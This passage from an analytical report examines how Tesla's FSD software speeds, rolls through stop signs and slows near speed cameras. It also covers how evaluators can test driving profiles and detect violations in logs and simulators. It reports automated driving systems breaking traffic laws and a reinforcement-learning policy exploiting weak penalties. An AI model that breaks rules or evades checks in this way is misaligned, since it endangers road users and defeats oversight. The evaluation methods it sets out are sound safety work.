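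The feature also makes speed-camera records less useful as evidence, because a city that used them to estimate how often FSD speeds would get too low a figure.

In France the slowdown itself might be illegal. Tesla Mag, a French site, pointed to article R413-15 of the highway code, which punishes drivers for having or using equipment that detects speed checks. The penalty includes the loss of six licence points. The version 15 release covers only the United States, and Tesla has not commented on the French rule.

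The same release notes list changes to driver monitoring, which uses a cabin camera to check that the driver is watching the road. Tesla made the camera work better with hats and sunglasses, and reduced the monitoring's "strictness in higher speed driver profiles". Five months earlier, a Teslarati writer had tried version 14.3.3 under several profiles. He had earlier found the monitoring lax under Standard, and he concluded that Tesla had tied it to the profile.

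Tesla did not publish how many seconds a driver may look away under each profile. At 75 mph, a car travels 34 metres every second. Someone could measure this by timing the warnings on a closed track, under every profile and in both versions. Until then, the notes support the claim that Tesla relaxed monitoring in faster profiles, but not a claim about how much less drivers watch the road.

### The defence that the driver chooses and supervises

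In a June 2026 letter, the Swedish Transport Administration asked European governments to vote against approving FSD until Tesla disabled the software's ability to speed. It objected to "allowing automated systems to systematically exceed legal speed limits".

Teslarati's *Tesla faces Full Self-Driving pushback in EU over 'speeding'* gives the usual defence that the car's speed depends on the driver's chosen profile, the driver can take over at any time, and Tesla tells drivers that they are responsible. It adds that Americans speed almost every day without software. The manual supports part of this, since the default profile is Sloth and a driver has to choose a faster one. When NHTSA questioned Tesla about the Mad Max profile, it also said, in a statement that Carrier Management (2025) reproduced, that the "human behind the wheel is fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws.

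But the driver now chooses a style of driving rather than a speed. Someone who picks Standard reads that the car drives at "normal speed" and may not expect it to go 5 mph over the limit. Teslarati's writer suggested restoring the old maximum-speed setting, so that a driver who got a ticket would have chosen the speed. A driver who picks a profile consents even less clearly to rolling stops, because Tesla no longer mentions them in the descriptions.

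Supervision also works better for speeding than for rolling stops. A car that drives 10 mph too fast usually does so for minutes, with its speed on the screen, so the driver has time to correct it. In a rolling stop, the car slows as expected, and the driver has very little time to notice that it isn't going to stop. At 2 m/s, it travels two metres in one second of doubt and may be over the line by then.

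Even if the driver is legally responsible, the software still caused the behaviour. In one statement, NHTSA put full responsibility on the driver and asked Tesla about the software. Drivers in 2021 had also chosen the Average or Assertive setting, but the rolling-stop function was still recalled.

### Driving the same route under two profiles

Published descriptions of the profiles suggest which behaviours to look for, but only comparing profiles can show that the profile causes a behaviour. Nedelea found little difference between the original profiles in normal driving, so the route should include many examples of the situation being tested, such as all-way stops with light traffic.

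Everything except the profile should stay the same, above all the software version. In Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.3.6 review* (2026), an owner described turns as more hesitant and less accurate than in the previous versions. Former labelers told Reuters that each update improved some behaviours and worsened others. Teslas can install updates overnight, so a tester who drives Chill on Monday and Mad Max on Tuesday may be comparing two versions unless automatic updates are turned off.

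The tester should switch between the profiles across laps, for example in the order Chill, Mad Max, Mad Max, Chill, so that changes in traffic and light affect both equally. The tester should also check the profile at the start of every lap, because the car keeps the last one selected and an accidental turn of the scroll wheel changes it.

The 2026 software makes recording easier because dashcam clips that an owner downloads to a phone now include the car's speed, its steering angle and whether FSD was on. The tester should log the profile separately and may need a roadside camera to see where the bumper was. Whoever judges the clips should not know which profile was active.

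A nervous driver may brake more often under Mad Max and so prevent some rolling stops. Approaches where the driver intervened therefore need a separate count. The tester can calculate the result twice, first counting all of these approaches as rolling stops and then counting none of them. If the two results lead to different conclusions, the test needs more data or a calmer driver.

Suppose the car makes 6 rolling stops in 200 approaches under one profile and 24 in 200 under another. The rates are 3 and 12 per cent, a difference of 9 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary by chance if someone repeated the test, is:

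√(0.03 × 0.97 / 200 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 200) = 0.026, or 2.6 points

A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 4 to about 14 points. It excludes zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. But the true effect could be as small as 4 points or as large as 14. (Rarer violations need many more approaches.)

The calculation treats the 200 approaches as independent, which they probably aren't. If the route has ten stop signs and the car passes each one 20 times, all 20 approaches to a sign share the same hedge, faded line and map entry. The car might have rolled all 20 times at one sign under the bolder profile. The other nine signs would then account for only 4 rolling stops in 180 approaches, and the profile might make no difference there. A table with one row per sign would show this. The test would be better with more signs and fewer passes of each.

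The car also made six rolling stops under the calmer profile, so something other than the bolder profile must have caused those. If the maker withdrew the bolder profile, the car would still roll through 3 per cent of stop signs.

A tester who lets the car roll through a stop sign on a public road is breaking the law. A closed track with real signs avoids this, but the car may behave differently there. According to Tesla's manual, FSD sets its speed partly from navigation data and from the past driving of other Teslas, and a private track may have neither. One compromise is to use public roads for speed profiles that stay within the limit and a track for everything else.

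### Switching suspected triggers on and off

If the profile matters, the tester next needs to find out which other conditions must hold before the car breaks the rule. The rolling-stop function that Tesla recalled in 2022 required seven conditions to hold at once. Testing every combination would take 2⁷, or 128, set-ups. A tester who suspects that all seven are necessary needs only eight: one in which every condition holds, and seven that each break a different condition. If the car rolls through the stop only in the first set-up, each condition is necessary.

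This shortcut fails if either of two triggers is enough to cause the behaviour. Suppose a car speeds when its map shows too high a limit, and also when the traffic around it is speeding. If both triggers are present, the car still speeds after either one is removed, so a tester might wrongly rule out each in turn. The tester should therefore also start with no triggers present and add them one at a time.

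How the behaviour varies between roads can help to distinguish a coded rule from a learned habit. Tesla's function never rolled where any road into the intersection had a limit above 30 mph, so a tester would have seen rolling stops at a 30 mph crossing and none at a similar 35 mph crossing. Human drivers have no such cut-off, so a network that copied them would probably roll a little less often as roads got faster. The car's lowest speed on each approach can also help, because a coded maximum of 5.6 mph produces no rolling stops just above that speed, while a habit produces a wider spread of speeds.

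Neither sign is conclusive. A coded rule's cut-off looks blurred if the perception software often misjudges the rule's inputs, and a network can learn a sharp cut-off if its training examples include drives by older, rule-based software.

A tester can check perception on a track by covering the stop sign, moving it or partly hiding it behind a branch. If the car still stops when the sign is covered, it may be relying on a map or a painted line. If it stops for a clean sign but rolls past a dirty one, the fault may lie in perception rather than the driving policy.

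Critics sometimes call a violation deliberate without tracing its cause. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* argued that since Tesla's cameras can read the signs, FSD "is deliberately choosing to break the law". The argument has some support for speeding under Mad Max because, according to Tesla's own notes, the maximum speed depends on the profile. It is weaker for stop signs, because cameras that can read them still miss some, and a network may have learned to roll through stops without anyone at Tesla intending it.

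A Belgian road test shows how hard it can be to tell whether unlawful driving comes from a setting, a coded rule or a learned habit. Johanna.be, a mobility organisation, found that FSD sped in 55 per cent of the 30 km/h zones it tested, averaging 44 km/h. According to the summary in Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, the screen showed the wrong limit in 90 per cent of those zones. It displayed 50 km/h even when the system had correctly read a 30 km/h sign moments earlier.

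If the software has set the limit at 50, a car driving at 44 is obeying that limit. The fault would then lie between reading the sign and deciding which limit applies, perhaps because an old map entry overrode the camera. But the screen is imperfect evidence of which limit the software is using. Tesla warns in its manual that the display may not show everything FSD takes into account. A tester could settle the question by repeating the drive in a zone where the screen correctly shows 30. If the car still drives at 44, the wrong limit isn't the explanation.

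In the same test, FSD repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists in cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids it. On one drive it tried to overtake the same cyclist four times, and the supervising driver aborted each attempt. The car also failed to recognise the speed limit correctly in every cycle street tested. The software may not have identified the cycle streets, or it may have identified them but had no rule against overtaking there.

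### Habits learned from human drivers

Until 2023, FSD's driving policy consisted mostly of code. At a demonstration of version 12 that August, Elon Musk said that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code and that version 12 had "basically none of that". He added that the car had no line of code for stopping at a stop sign (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*).

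Version 12 instead learned from recordings of people driving. In Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, quoted in Greenspun (2023), a Tesla engineer named Shroff explains that the network "learns from millions of examples of what humans have done" and picks a path to match. It worked poorly with fewer than a million video clips and very well after about 1.5 million.

Such a network learns how often people do something as well as how they do it. Suppose people stop fully in a share *q* of approaches that look alike, and the network gives a full stop the probability *p*. A common training method adjusts the network to make this average penalty as small as possible:

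−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

The penalty is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If people stop fully at 2 per cent of empty crossings, the network learns to give a full stop a probability of 2 per cent.

A car trained by imitation can stop less often than the drivers it copied, depending on how its software turns probabilities into driving. If the software picks an action at random according to the probabilities, the car stops 2 times in 100. If it always takes the most likely action, the car never stops. If engineers trained the network to predict a single speed with the smallest squared error, it learns the average speed. With 2 per cent of drivers at zero and the rest at 2 m/s, that average is 1.96 m/s, so the car rolls every time.

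### How rare were full stops in Tesla's data?

At the version 12 demonstration, Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's Autopilot software team, said that only 0.5 per cent of people stop at stop signs, a figure that Kothari reports came from data Tesla had analysed. It is far below the roughly 15 per cent that researchers counted at clear crossings decades ago.

Both figures could be right. A person at the roadside may count a car that slows to 0.3 m/s as stopped, while the car's sensors record that it kept moving. Tesla may also have counted only stops made before the line. Elluswamy did not give a speed threshold, a stopping zone or a number of approaches, so nobody outside Tesla can check the 0.5 per cent figure.

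The figure also describes human drivers, not the clips Tesla used in training. In Isaacson's account, Tesla used only clips in which people had handled a situation well, and Musk told the labelers who graded them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". This selection could raise the share of full stops or leave it much the same, because a passenger might like a slow, smooth roll through an empty crossing. According to Teslarati, the biography also mentions that federal safety officials were studying whether to allow self-driving cars to copy human habits such as creeping at stop signs.

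Musk said at the demonstration that Tesla had artificially trained the car to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. During the same drive, the Model S slowed at a stop sign, crossed the painted line without stopping and drove on. One rolling stop isn't enough to estimate how often the car did this, but it shows that the training had not fully removed the habit from that version.

Habits can also enter through other data. According to Tesla's manual, FSD's speed depends partly on the past driving of other Teslas, so the software could drive faster on a road where owners usually speed. In version 15, the network also learns the first and last parts of a route from the routes that other Tesla drivers prefer. If many of them make a banned left turn out of a car park, the network could learn to do the same unless something filters it out.

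### Changing a learned habit

The simplest remedy is to give the rare lawful examples more weight in training. If 2 per cent of the examples are full stops, giving each a weight of 49 makes them half of the weighted total, because 0.02 × 49 equals 0.98, the share made up by the other examples. At Elluswamy's 0.5 per cent, the weight would have to be 199. Half is still not enough for a car that should always stop. Raising full stops from 2 per cent to 99 per cent of the total would require a weight of 4,851 for each one.

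Large weights make the training depend on few examples. If 2,000 of 100,000 approaches are full stops weighted 49 and the rest are weighted 1, the weighted set is about as informative as 7,800 equally weighted approaches. This figure comes from a standard formula, which divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Large weights also magnify labeling errors, since a rolling stop mislabeled as a full stop counts 49 times.

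Giving full stops extra weight in training may also teach the network to stop for cars but still roll through empty crossings, because people stop fully mostly when there is cross traffic. Engineers can avoid this by weighting empty crossings separately, but they have the fewest lawful examples there. They could also pay people to record proper stops.

Another remedy is reinforcement learning, in which the network is trained by trial and error, usually in simulation, and receives points for good results. Engineers can subtract points for each violation. Suppose the network earns one point for every second it saves, and a rolling stop saves 2.25 seconds. A penalty of 5 points makes stopping the better choice if the simulator detects every rolling stop. If it detects only 40 per cent of them, the expected penalty is 2 points, so a rolling stop still gains 0.25 points on average.

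The network will also exploit a badly written rule, such as one that sets no minimum stopping time or no stopping zone. A very large penalty may make the car less likely to enter the intersection at all. What the network learns about simulated signs may not carry over to faded ones on real streets.

Drivers' takeovers could serve as a training signal, but a poor one for stop signs. Few drivers brake to prevent a slow roll through an empty crossing, while an impatient one may press the accelerator to cut a proper stop short. A network rewarded for avoiding both kinds of takeover would learn to roll. The reasons drivers give for taking over can also be unreliable. After each takeover, version 14 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving showed a menu that stayed on the screen until the driver picked Parking, Navigation, Critical or Other. Many owners were so annoyed that they always pressed Critical, according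 to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026). Tesla dropped the menu in version 15.

Any retraining can disturb behaviour that was already good. Musk wrote in November 2026 that supervised fine-tuning, or further training of a finished network on chosen examples, was "like getting a haircut with a chainsaw", and that sensible behaviour belongs in the main training. Screens at Tesla's Utah office showed the miles FSD drove between interventions, a figure that a former labeler told Reuters went up and down "like the stock market". An engineer who retrains the network to stop at signs therefore also has to retest turns and lane changes.

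The third remedy leaves the network unchanged and adds a coded check on its output. If the planned path crosses a stop line and the car has not yet come to a complete stop in front of it, the check replaces the plan with braking. This works under every profile, and an engineer can test it separately from the network. The check has to record that the car has stopped, or it would brake again as soon as the car started to move.

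The check also needs enough distance to stop the car. A car at 13 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² takes 28 metres to stop, so the check must act at least that far from the line. If the network's planned path rolls through the stop, the check may act late and make the stop abrupt. Retraining the network to slow down earlier would therefore still help.

A coded check works only if the software identifies signs correctly. It won't stop the car for a sign that the cameras miss, and it will brake for signs that don't apply, such as one facing a side road. Suppose a million cars each pass 20 intersections a day where they have no stop sign, and the software detects a stop sign by mistake in one of every 100,000 passes. That makes 200 needless stops a day, some with another car close behind. A similar check on speed would have held the Belgian test car to 50 km/h whenever the software registered the limit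 as 50. Engineers would also have to code exceptions, such as a police officer waving cars through, which would bring back some of the code that version 12 removed.

Public results from 2025 and 2026 don't show which of these remedies Tesla used or how well they worked. Electrek's report of rolling stops under the new Mad Max profile came two years after Musk said Tesla had trained the car to stop. Without a matched drive under another profile, nobody can tell whether Mad Max brought the habit back or made an existing one easier to notice. Four former employees told Reuters that Tesla often started repair projects after news reports or social media posts about a mistake, including a project on railroad crossings. If so, a common violation that gets little attention may wait longer for a fix than a rare one caught on video.

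Tesla's main claim for version 15 is a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, noted that Tesla gave no starting figure or driving conditions. Even if the claim is correct, the car could still roll through stop signs as often as before, because a driver who lets it roll through an empty intersection hasn't intervened.

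## Detecting violations in recorded drives

If a car rolls through one stop sign in a hundred, a person reviewing its recordings has to watch 99 lawful stops for each violation. Evaluators therefore start with a program that reads the drive log (a time-stamped record of the car's speed and position, usually with video) and lists suspected violations. For stop signs, the program has to find each approach to a sign, locate the stop line, align the speed, position and video in time, apply the rule, and send doubtful cases to a person. Each step adds errors, which can hide real violations or produce false ones.

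### Finding the approaches

Barnwal, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections*, studied whether type 1 diabetes affects how people stop. They fitted recorders to the cars of 32 drivers around Omaha, Nebraska, for four weeks. To locate stop intersections in Nebraska, they used vision software to detect stop signs in the road video, then clustered the detections with the places where drivers stopped. For neighbouring Iowa, they used an existing database.

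Clustering helps because people pass the same corners repeatedly, so software that misses a sign on one trip may detect it on another. But if a tree always hides the sign, the software can identify the intersection only from where drivers stopped, and it may never find a corner where nobody stops.

A map avoids that problem but may be out of date. The detector then misses violations at stop signs the map lacks and flags cars that correctly drive through where the city has removed a sign. *iTV* (2020) matched GPS traces from two Chinese cities to mapped local restrictions on turning, parking and speed. If nearly every driver seems to break the rule at a corner, the map may be wrong, so an evaluator should check the sign before blaming the drivers.

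The detector must also ignore signs that face another road. Li, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction dataset of autonomous vehicles with traffic lights and signs*, searched 526,731 clips, each 9.1 seconds long, from the driverless-taxi company Waymo's cars. For each clip, they took the stop sign nearest to the car's starting position and kept the clip only if the car slowed down approaching it. They reasoned that a car that didn't slow either had missed the sign or was in a lane the sign didn't control.

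That filter suited their purpose of collecting examples of how automated cars stop. In a violation detector, it would discard the most serious offence, driving through without braking. Li and colleagues also required a complete or nearly complete stop, so their roughly 44,000 stop-sign encounters can't provide a violation rate. A better filter uses the car's lane and direction of travel to decide whether the sign applies, regardless of what the car did next.

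### Measuring where and whether the car stopped

Ordinary satellite positioning is often wrong by a metre or more, and by several metres between tall buildings. If a car stops half a metre before the stop line and the recorded position is off by one metre, the log can show the car half a metre past the line. Many logs record the position of the antenna or the centre of the car, so the detector has to add the distance to the front bumper.

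Li and colleagues allowed for such errors by accepting any stop within five metres of the sign. This method finds most real stops, but it also accepts stops made with the bumper well over the line. Distinguishing these from lawful stops requires a more precise measurement, such as video that shows both the bumper and the line.

Speed is hard to measure near zero. Many wheel sensors produce a pulse each time the car moves a few centimetres. At one pulse every 4 centimetres, a car creeping at 0.1 m/s produces a pulse every 0.4 seconds and looks stationary in between. The standard speed reading from a car's diagnostic port comes in whole kilometres per hour, or steps of 0.28 m/s, which is too coarse for a threshold of 0.1 m/s.

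The Waymo data has the opposite problem, because its speeds never read exactly zero. Li and colleagues counted a car at a stop sign as stopped if it spent at least half a second in total below 0.5 m/s. A car can pass this test by rolling steadily at 0.4 m/s, or by dipping below the threshold five times for a tenth of a second each.

The data was also noisy. In normal driving, jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, should not switch between positive and negative more than once a second. At all-way stops, it did so in 98.6 per cent of the one-second windows. Smoothing reduced this to 59.6 per cent, but a filter strong enough to remove noise may also remove a real stop that lasted a fraction of a second. An evaluator should therefore apply the rule to both the raw and the smoothed speeds and review any approach where the results differ.

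A recorder that samples too slowly can miss a short stop. Barnwal and colleagues' device logged data once a second. A car that brakes at 2 m/s², stands still for 0.2 seconds and pulls away at the same rate spends only 0.7 seconds below 0.5 m/s, so a once-a-second log has about a 30 per cent chance of containing no sample from that period. Barnwal and colleagues had a person judge each stop from the video instead of relying on the log.

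The video and the speed record often use different clocks. If the video runs 0.3 seconds late, a car moving at 2.5 m/s appears 0.75 metres from its true position. An evaluator can align the two with an event visible in both, such as the moment the car moves off after a long red light. Checking one event near the start of the drive and another near the end shows whether the clocks drifted apart.

### Applying the rule and choosing cases for review

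The detector can now apply the stop-sign formula and calculate its robustness, the margin by which the car met or broke the rule. A person should review stop-sign approaches with a robustness near zero, because a small measurement error could reverse the verdict.

*FixDrive* (2025) finds the moment of a violation by replaying the recording one time step at a time and stopping at the first step where the robustness is zero or less. With a threshold slightly above zero, it finds the earlier near miss. In an example with a 60 km/h speed limit, the near miss comes five time steps before the violation.

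This method works for rules that must always hold, such as a speed limit. It fails for a stop sign, where the car only has to stop at some point before the line. The robustness is negative until the car stops, so the program would report a violation at the first sample of every approach. A stop-sign detector should wait until the bumper crosses the line and then check whether the car had stopped.

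A program that covers a whole traffic code must also select the rules that apply. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* uses a language model to match 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law to labels for road situations, such as "T-intersection". The model found about 95 per cent of the correct labels, but roughly a quarter of the labels it assigned were wrong. A wrong label can make a monitor apply the wrong rule or skip the right one, even if every formula is correct.

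Human reviewers can't judge some recordings either. Barnwal and colleagues dropped clips in which the video was poor, bad weather hid the road, or the driver turned into a driveway just before the sign. This was reasonable, but it left bad weather under-represented in their results. An evaluator should publish the number of dropped clips alongside the violation rate.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could take over some of the review. *DriveJudge* (2026) uses one to reassess rule-based scores that may be too strict. Its instructions include the example of a car that leaves the centre of its lane to avoid roadworks or make room for someone else, which a simple lane-keeping score would penalise. *Generalist Meets Specialists* (2026) tested a similar system on 1,999 yes-or-no questions from a city traffic police force. The system did better than the other models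 on four of six offences, with large gains in accuracy for red lights and seatbelts. The test did not cover stop signs.

*Understanding Real-World Traffic Safety through RoadSafe365 Benchmark* (2026), which introduces a collection of 36,196 dashcam and surveillance videos, reports that existing models have trouble recognising accidents and violations, which are rare, even when they interpret ordinary traffic well. For now, such models are more useful for choosing which clips a person should watch first than for making the final judgment.

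### Why the car's own perception is not enough

A car's log usually includes what its perception software detected. If the car runs a stop sign because the software missed it, the log won't include the sign, and a detector that relies on the log will find no violation.

This can badly distort the measured violation rate even if the software rarely misses a sign. Suppose a car approaches stop signs 10,000 times. It fails to detect 50 signs and drives past them without stopping, and it rolls past another 50 that it detects. The true violation rate is 1 per cent, but a perfect rule checker using the car's log would report about 0.5 per cent. If an update improved the driving policy but not perception, the reported rate could fall to zero while the car still drove past 50 signs without stopping.

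*Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor installed in an automated truck and supplied with data from the truck's own driving system. On a test site, the truck followed another vehicle too closely, cut in front of one and drove along a lane line. The monitor identified all three violations and took about 1.3 milliseconds per calculation. This is good evidence that it can apply rules quickly to correct data, but the tests did not include a case where the truck's data about its surroundings was wrong.

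Evaluators can check the car's log against other sources:

| Source | Advantage | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside camera | Can show the wheels, the line and the sign together | Covers one place and can't show whether the software was on |
| Drone | Shows the paths of all nearby vehicles from above | Flies for a short time, and trees can block its view |
| Second set of sensors in the car | Covers the whole drive | Often has the same blocked view as the first set |
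| Human labelling of video | A person can recognise a police officer's signal or a wave | Is slow and depends on the quality of the video |

Yu and colleagues tested their monitor on human drivers using two sets of drone recordings. The motorway recordings averaged about four and a half minutes, and the intersection recordings about 18 minutes. These are long enough to study frequent offences, but a drone at a quiet stop sign might record no violations by a particular car model.

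Using two sources helps only if they fail for different reasons. A branch that hides a sign from the car's camera will probably hide it from a dashcam beside it, and two people watching the same blurred clip can make the same mistake. One practical approach is to list all the signs on the route in advance, on foot or from recent street images, and place roadside cameras at a random sample of them. The list reveals approaches missing from the car's log, and the cameras show how often the log is wrong about whether the car stopped.

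### False alarms when violations are rare

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 approaches are true violations, and the detector catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the lawful approaches:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True violations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Lawful approaches | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

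Only 95 of the 293 alarms, about a third, are correct. The detector wrongly flags a small share of lawful approaches, but lawful approaches outnumber violations 99 to 1. An evaluator who counted every alarm as a violation without reviewing it would report a violation rate of 2.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

The same detector would look far better if tested on human drivers. In 62 per cent of the 3,004 recorded approaches that Barnwal and colleagues analysed, the driver made a rolling stop or did not stop at all. At that rate, 10,000 approaches would produce 5,890 correct alarms and 76 false ones, so almost 99 per cent of the alarms would be correct. A developer who reports only the share of correct alarms from tests on human drivers will mislead readers about how well the detector works on software that usually stops.

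Of the 767 lane changes in Yu and colleagues' tests, 33 clearly interfered with the car behind, for instance by making it brake. The threshold they chose missed 8 of these and wrongly flagged 160 other lane changes, so only 25 of 185 alarms, or 14 per cent, were right. For left turns across oncoming traffic, they chose a threshold that produced 9 false alarms but missed 42 violations.

If the evaluator knows the detector's error rates, it can correct the total without reviewing each alarm. Let *A* be the share of approaches flagged, *s* the share of violations caught and *f* the share of lawful approaches wrongly flagged. Then:

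true violation rate = (*A* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example this gives (0.0293 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02), or 1 per cent. But the result is very sensitive to *f*. An evaluator who believed *f* was 2.5 per cent would calculate a rate of under 0.5 per cent. When violations are rare, reviewing the alarms is usually safer than correcting the total.

Tesla asked NHTSA for more time to review its own records. At two minutes per clip, reviewing 293 alarms takes about ten hours, compared with more than 300 hours for all 10,000 approaches.

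But reviewers who see only the alarms can't find the violations the detector missed. *DashCop* (2025) describes a dashcam system that detects offences by motorcyclists, such as riding without a helmet, and drafts tickets for them. Human review removes the system's false alarms and raises its F1 score to 82.05 per cent. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of violations caught. If every remaining alarm is right, the system catches about 70 per cent of violations, and the other 30 per cent never reach a reviewer.

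To estimate how many violations the detector missed, a reviewer has to check a large random sample of the approaches it didn't flag. If the reviewer checks 500 of the 9,707 unflagged approaches and finds no violation, the true share of violations among all 9,707 could still be as high as 0.6 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), or 58 missed violations. Sampling more heavily from approaches with a robustness just above zero finds borderline misses faster, but it won't find signs missing from the log, which is another reason to make an independent list of signs.

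### What rule monitors found in recorded traffic

Yu and colleagues ran their monitor on about five hours of motorway traffic and 16 hours at four Chinese intersections with traffic lights. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* applied formal rules to recordings from Germany and China, including the "zipper merge", in which drivers from two lanes take turns. All of these recordings show human drivers.

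| Rule | Recorded traffic | Share of vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limits, including minimum speeds | Chinese motorways | 95% of 18,953 |
| Following distance | Chinese motorways | 84% of 18,261 |
| Changing lanes without impeding others | Chinese motorways | 19% of 3,729 |
| No driving along a lane line | Chinese motorways | 4% of 4,181 |
| No driving through a red light | Chinese intersections | 4% of 12,994 |
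| Left turns give way to oncoming traffic | Chinese intersections | 2% of 5,467 |
| Zipper merge | Germany | About 1% |
| Zipper merge | China | More than 2% |

The 95 per cent for speed includes vehicles that drove too slowly as well as those that drove too fast. Some lanes had a minimum speed of 100 km/h, and Yu and colleagues explain that congestion kept most vehicles below it. They describe one car travelling at 55.5 km/h, 19.7 metres behind the next, where the rules required at least 100 km/h and 50 metres. The monitor applied the written rules correctly, but no driver could have obeyed them in that traffic. An evaluator should distinguish slow driving from speeding and report congested periods separately.

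The 4 per cent violation rate for lane lines depends on a threshold that isn't in the law. Yu and colleagues found that 99 per cent of vehicles changing lanes spent no more than six seconds on the line, so they treated anything longer as a violation and applied that limit to the same recordings. The low rate is therefore partly a result of how they chose the limit, and doesn't show that drivers obeyed an outside standard. They also suggest that curved roads may explain some of the alarms.

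The difference in zipper merging also has several possible explanations. Driver behavior or traffic may differ between the two countries, or a rule written for Germany may not match Chinese law or custom.

Excluding some approaches can also change a result. When Barnwal and colleagues removed those where another vehicle or a pedestrian affected the driver, or where someone outside the study was driving, the share without a full stop rose from 62 per cent of 3,004 approaches to 79 per cent of the remaining 1,660. The share also depends on the reviewers' definitions. A full stop had to last at least two seconds, and a rolling stop meant that the car never stopped completely, so a one-second stop fitted neither category.

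*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* reports a field test of 20 automated driving systems from research institutions at a national competition in China. Each car carried a monitor in its boot and drove on real roads while a computer added virtual traffic around it. The monitor found that 85 per cent of the systems crossed lane markings illegally, for example by crossing a double yellow line. More than half failed to yield to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians.

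The virtual traffic made detection easier, because the monitor received the exact position of every simulated car and did not depend on the test car's cameras. Experts confirmed the monitor's results. But the researchers had designed the 15 test scenarios to provoke violations, and 85 per cent is the share of systems that committed the offence. The figure therefore does not show how often these systems, or cars on sale, break lane rules in ordinary driving.

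### Attributing a violation to the driver or the software

When a car has driver-assistance software, the detector must also establish who or what was controlling the car. Barnwal and colleagues had a simpler version of this problem because someone other than the participant was driving in 11 per cent of their stops, which they could see on the cabin video. But a camera pointed at the driver's face doesn't show whether the software or the driver's foot is controlling the speed.

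The log needs to record the state of the software, the positions of both pedals and the driver's steering input. Recording that FSD was on is not enough, because the driver can press the accelerator without switching it off. If the driver does this just before a stop sign, the resulting roll will look as if it was caused by the software unless the log includes pedal data.

The timing of a takeover matters as well. A car approaching the line at 5 m/s needs 4.2 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s². It reaches that last braking point 0.8 seconds before the line. Three cases show how the evaluator could use it:

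- The driver takes over three seconds before the line, with 15 metres left. Gentle braking would still stop the car, so the evaluator attributes the violation to the driver.
- The driver takes over 0.4 seconds before the line, with two metres left. Stopping would now take more than 6 m/s², close to an emergency stop, so the evaluator attributes the violation to the software.
- The driver takes over 1.3 seconds before the line. Stopping is still possible, but the driver has only half a second to react before the last braking point, so the cause is unclear.

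The clocks also have to agree, because in these cases a half-second error between the takeover record and the position record could put a violation in the wrong category.

If the driver pressed the accelerator, an evaluator also has to judge whether the software would have stopped without that input. If the car was already braking hard enough to stop at the line, it probably would have. If it was holding a steady 4 m/s only two metres from the line, it was already too close for an ordinary stop. The maker may be able to tell from the software's planned path, if the log includes it, but an outside evaluator usually has only a record of the car's movement.

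Published results should include unclear cases. Suppose an evaluator attributes 60 of 100 violations to the software and 15 to the driver, and can't decide about the other 25. If the software was on for 8,000 of 10,000 recorded approaches, its violation rate is between 0.75 per cent (60 in 8,000) and 1.06 per cent (85 in 8,000). Dividing by all 10,000 would understate the rate, because it would include approaches that the software didn't drive.

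To find violations that the driver may have prevented, the evaluator can look for approaches where the driver braked after the last braking point, when the software had not yet slowed the car enough to stop normally.

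## Testing driving policies in simulation and benchmarks

A recorded drive contains only the situations the car encountered, and the supervising driver may have prevented some violations. In a simulator, an evaluator can send a driving policy to the same stop sign a thousand times without a driver intervening or anyone being at risk. Many researchers use shared benchmarks, fixed sets of simulated scenes with a scoring formula. A good score shows lawful driving only if the simulator allows the policy to make mistakes and the formula counts them.

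### Replay and closed-loop simulation

The self-driving company Motional built nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded human driving, around three kinds of test:

| Test | Where the tested car goes | What others do |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | Where the human drove | Follow the recording |
| Closed-loop, non-reactive | Where the policy drives it | Follow the recording |
| Closed-loop, reactive | Where the policy drives it | Vehicles react, pedestrians follow the recording |

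In the open-loop test, the policy produces a plan at each time step. The simulator compares the plan with what the human driver did next, then moves the car along the human's path whatever the plan was. If the human braked for a stop sign, the car is already slowing as it reaches the line, so a policy that would never have started braking can still score well by predicting that the car will keep slowing.

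The open-loop test also tolerates large errors. Suppose the human brakes to a stop from 2.5 m/s at 2 m/s², waits one second and accelerates away at the same rate. A plan to roll through at a steady 2.5 m/s would put the car 5.6 metres ahead of the human after 3.5 seconds. nuPlan accepts average errors of up to 8 metres, so this plan could pass. If the human also rolled through, the plan would match the human's driving almost perfectly.

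In a closed-loop test, the policy's own actions determine how fast the car reaches the line, whether it stops and how long it waits, all of which the stop-sign formula requires.

Replayed traffic is still a problem in a closed-loop test because it doesn't react to the policy. If the human driver rolled through a stop sign and the policy stops, the recorded car behind may hit it. nuPlan doesn't count a collision against a car that was stationary when hit, but at an all-way stop the replayed cars also enter the intersection at their recorded times, regardless of whose turn it now is. Motional acknowledged that the simulation can become unrealistic when the policy departs from the recording, and added reactive vehicles partly to avoid such false collisions.

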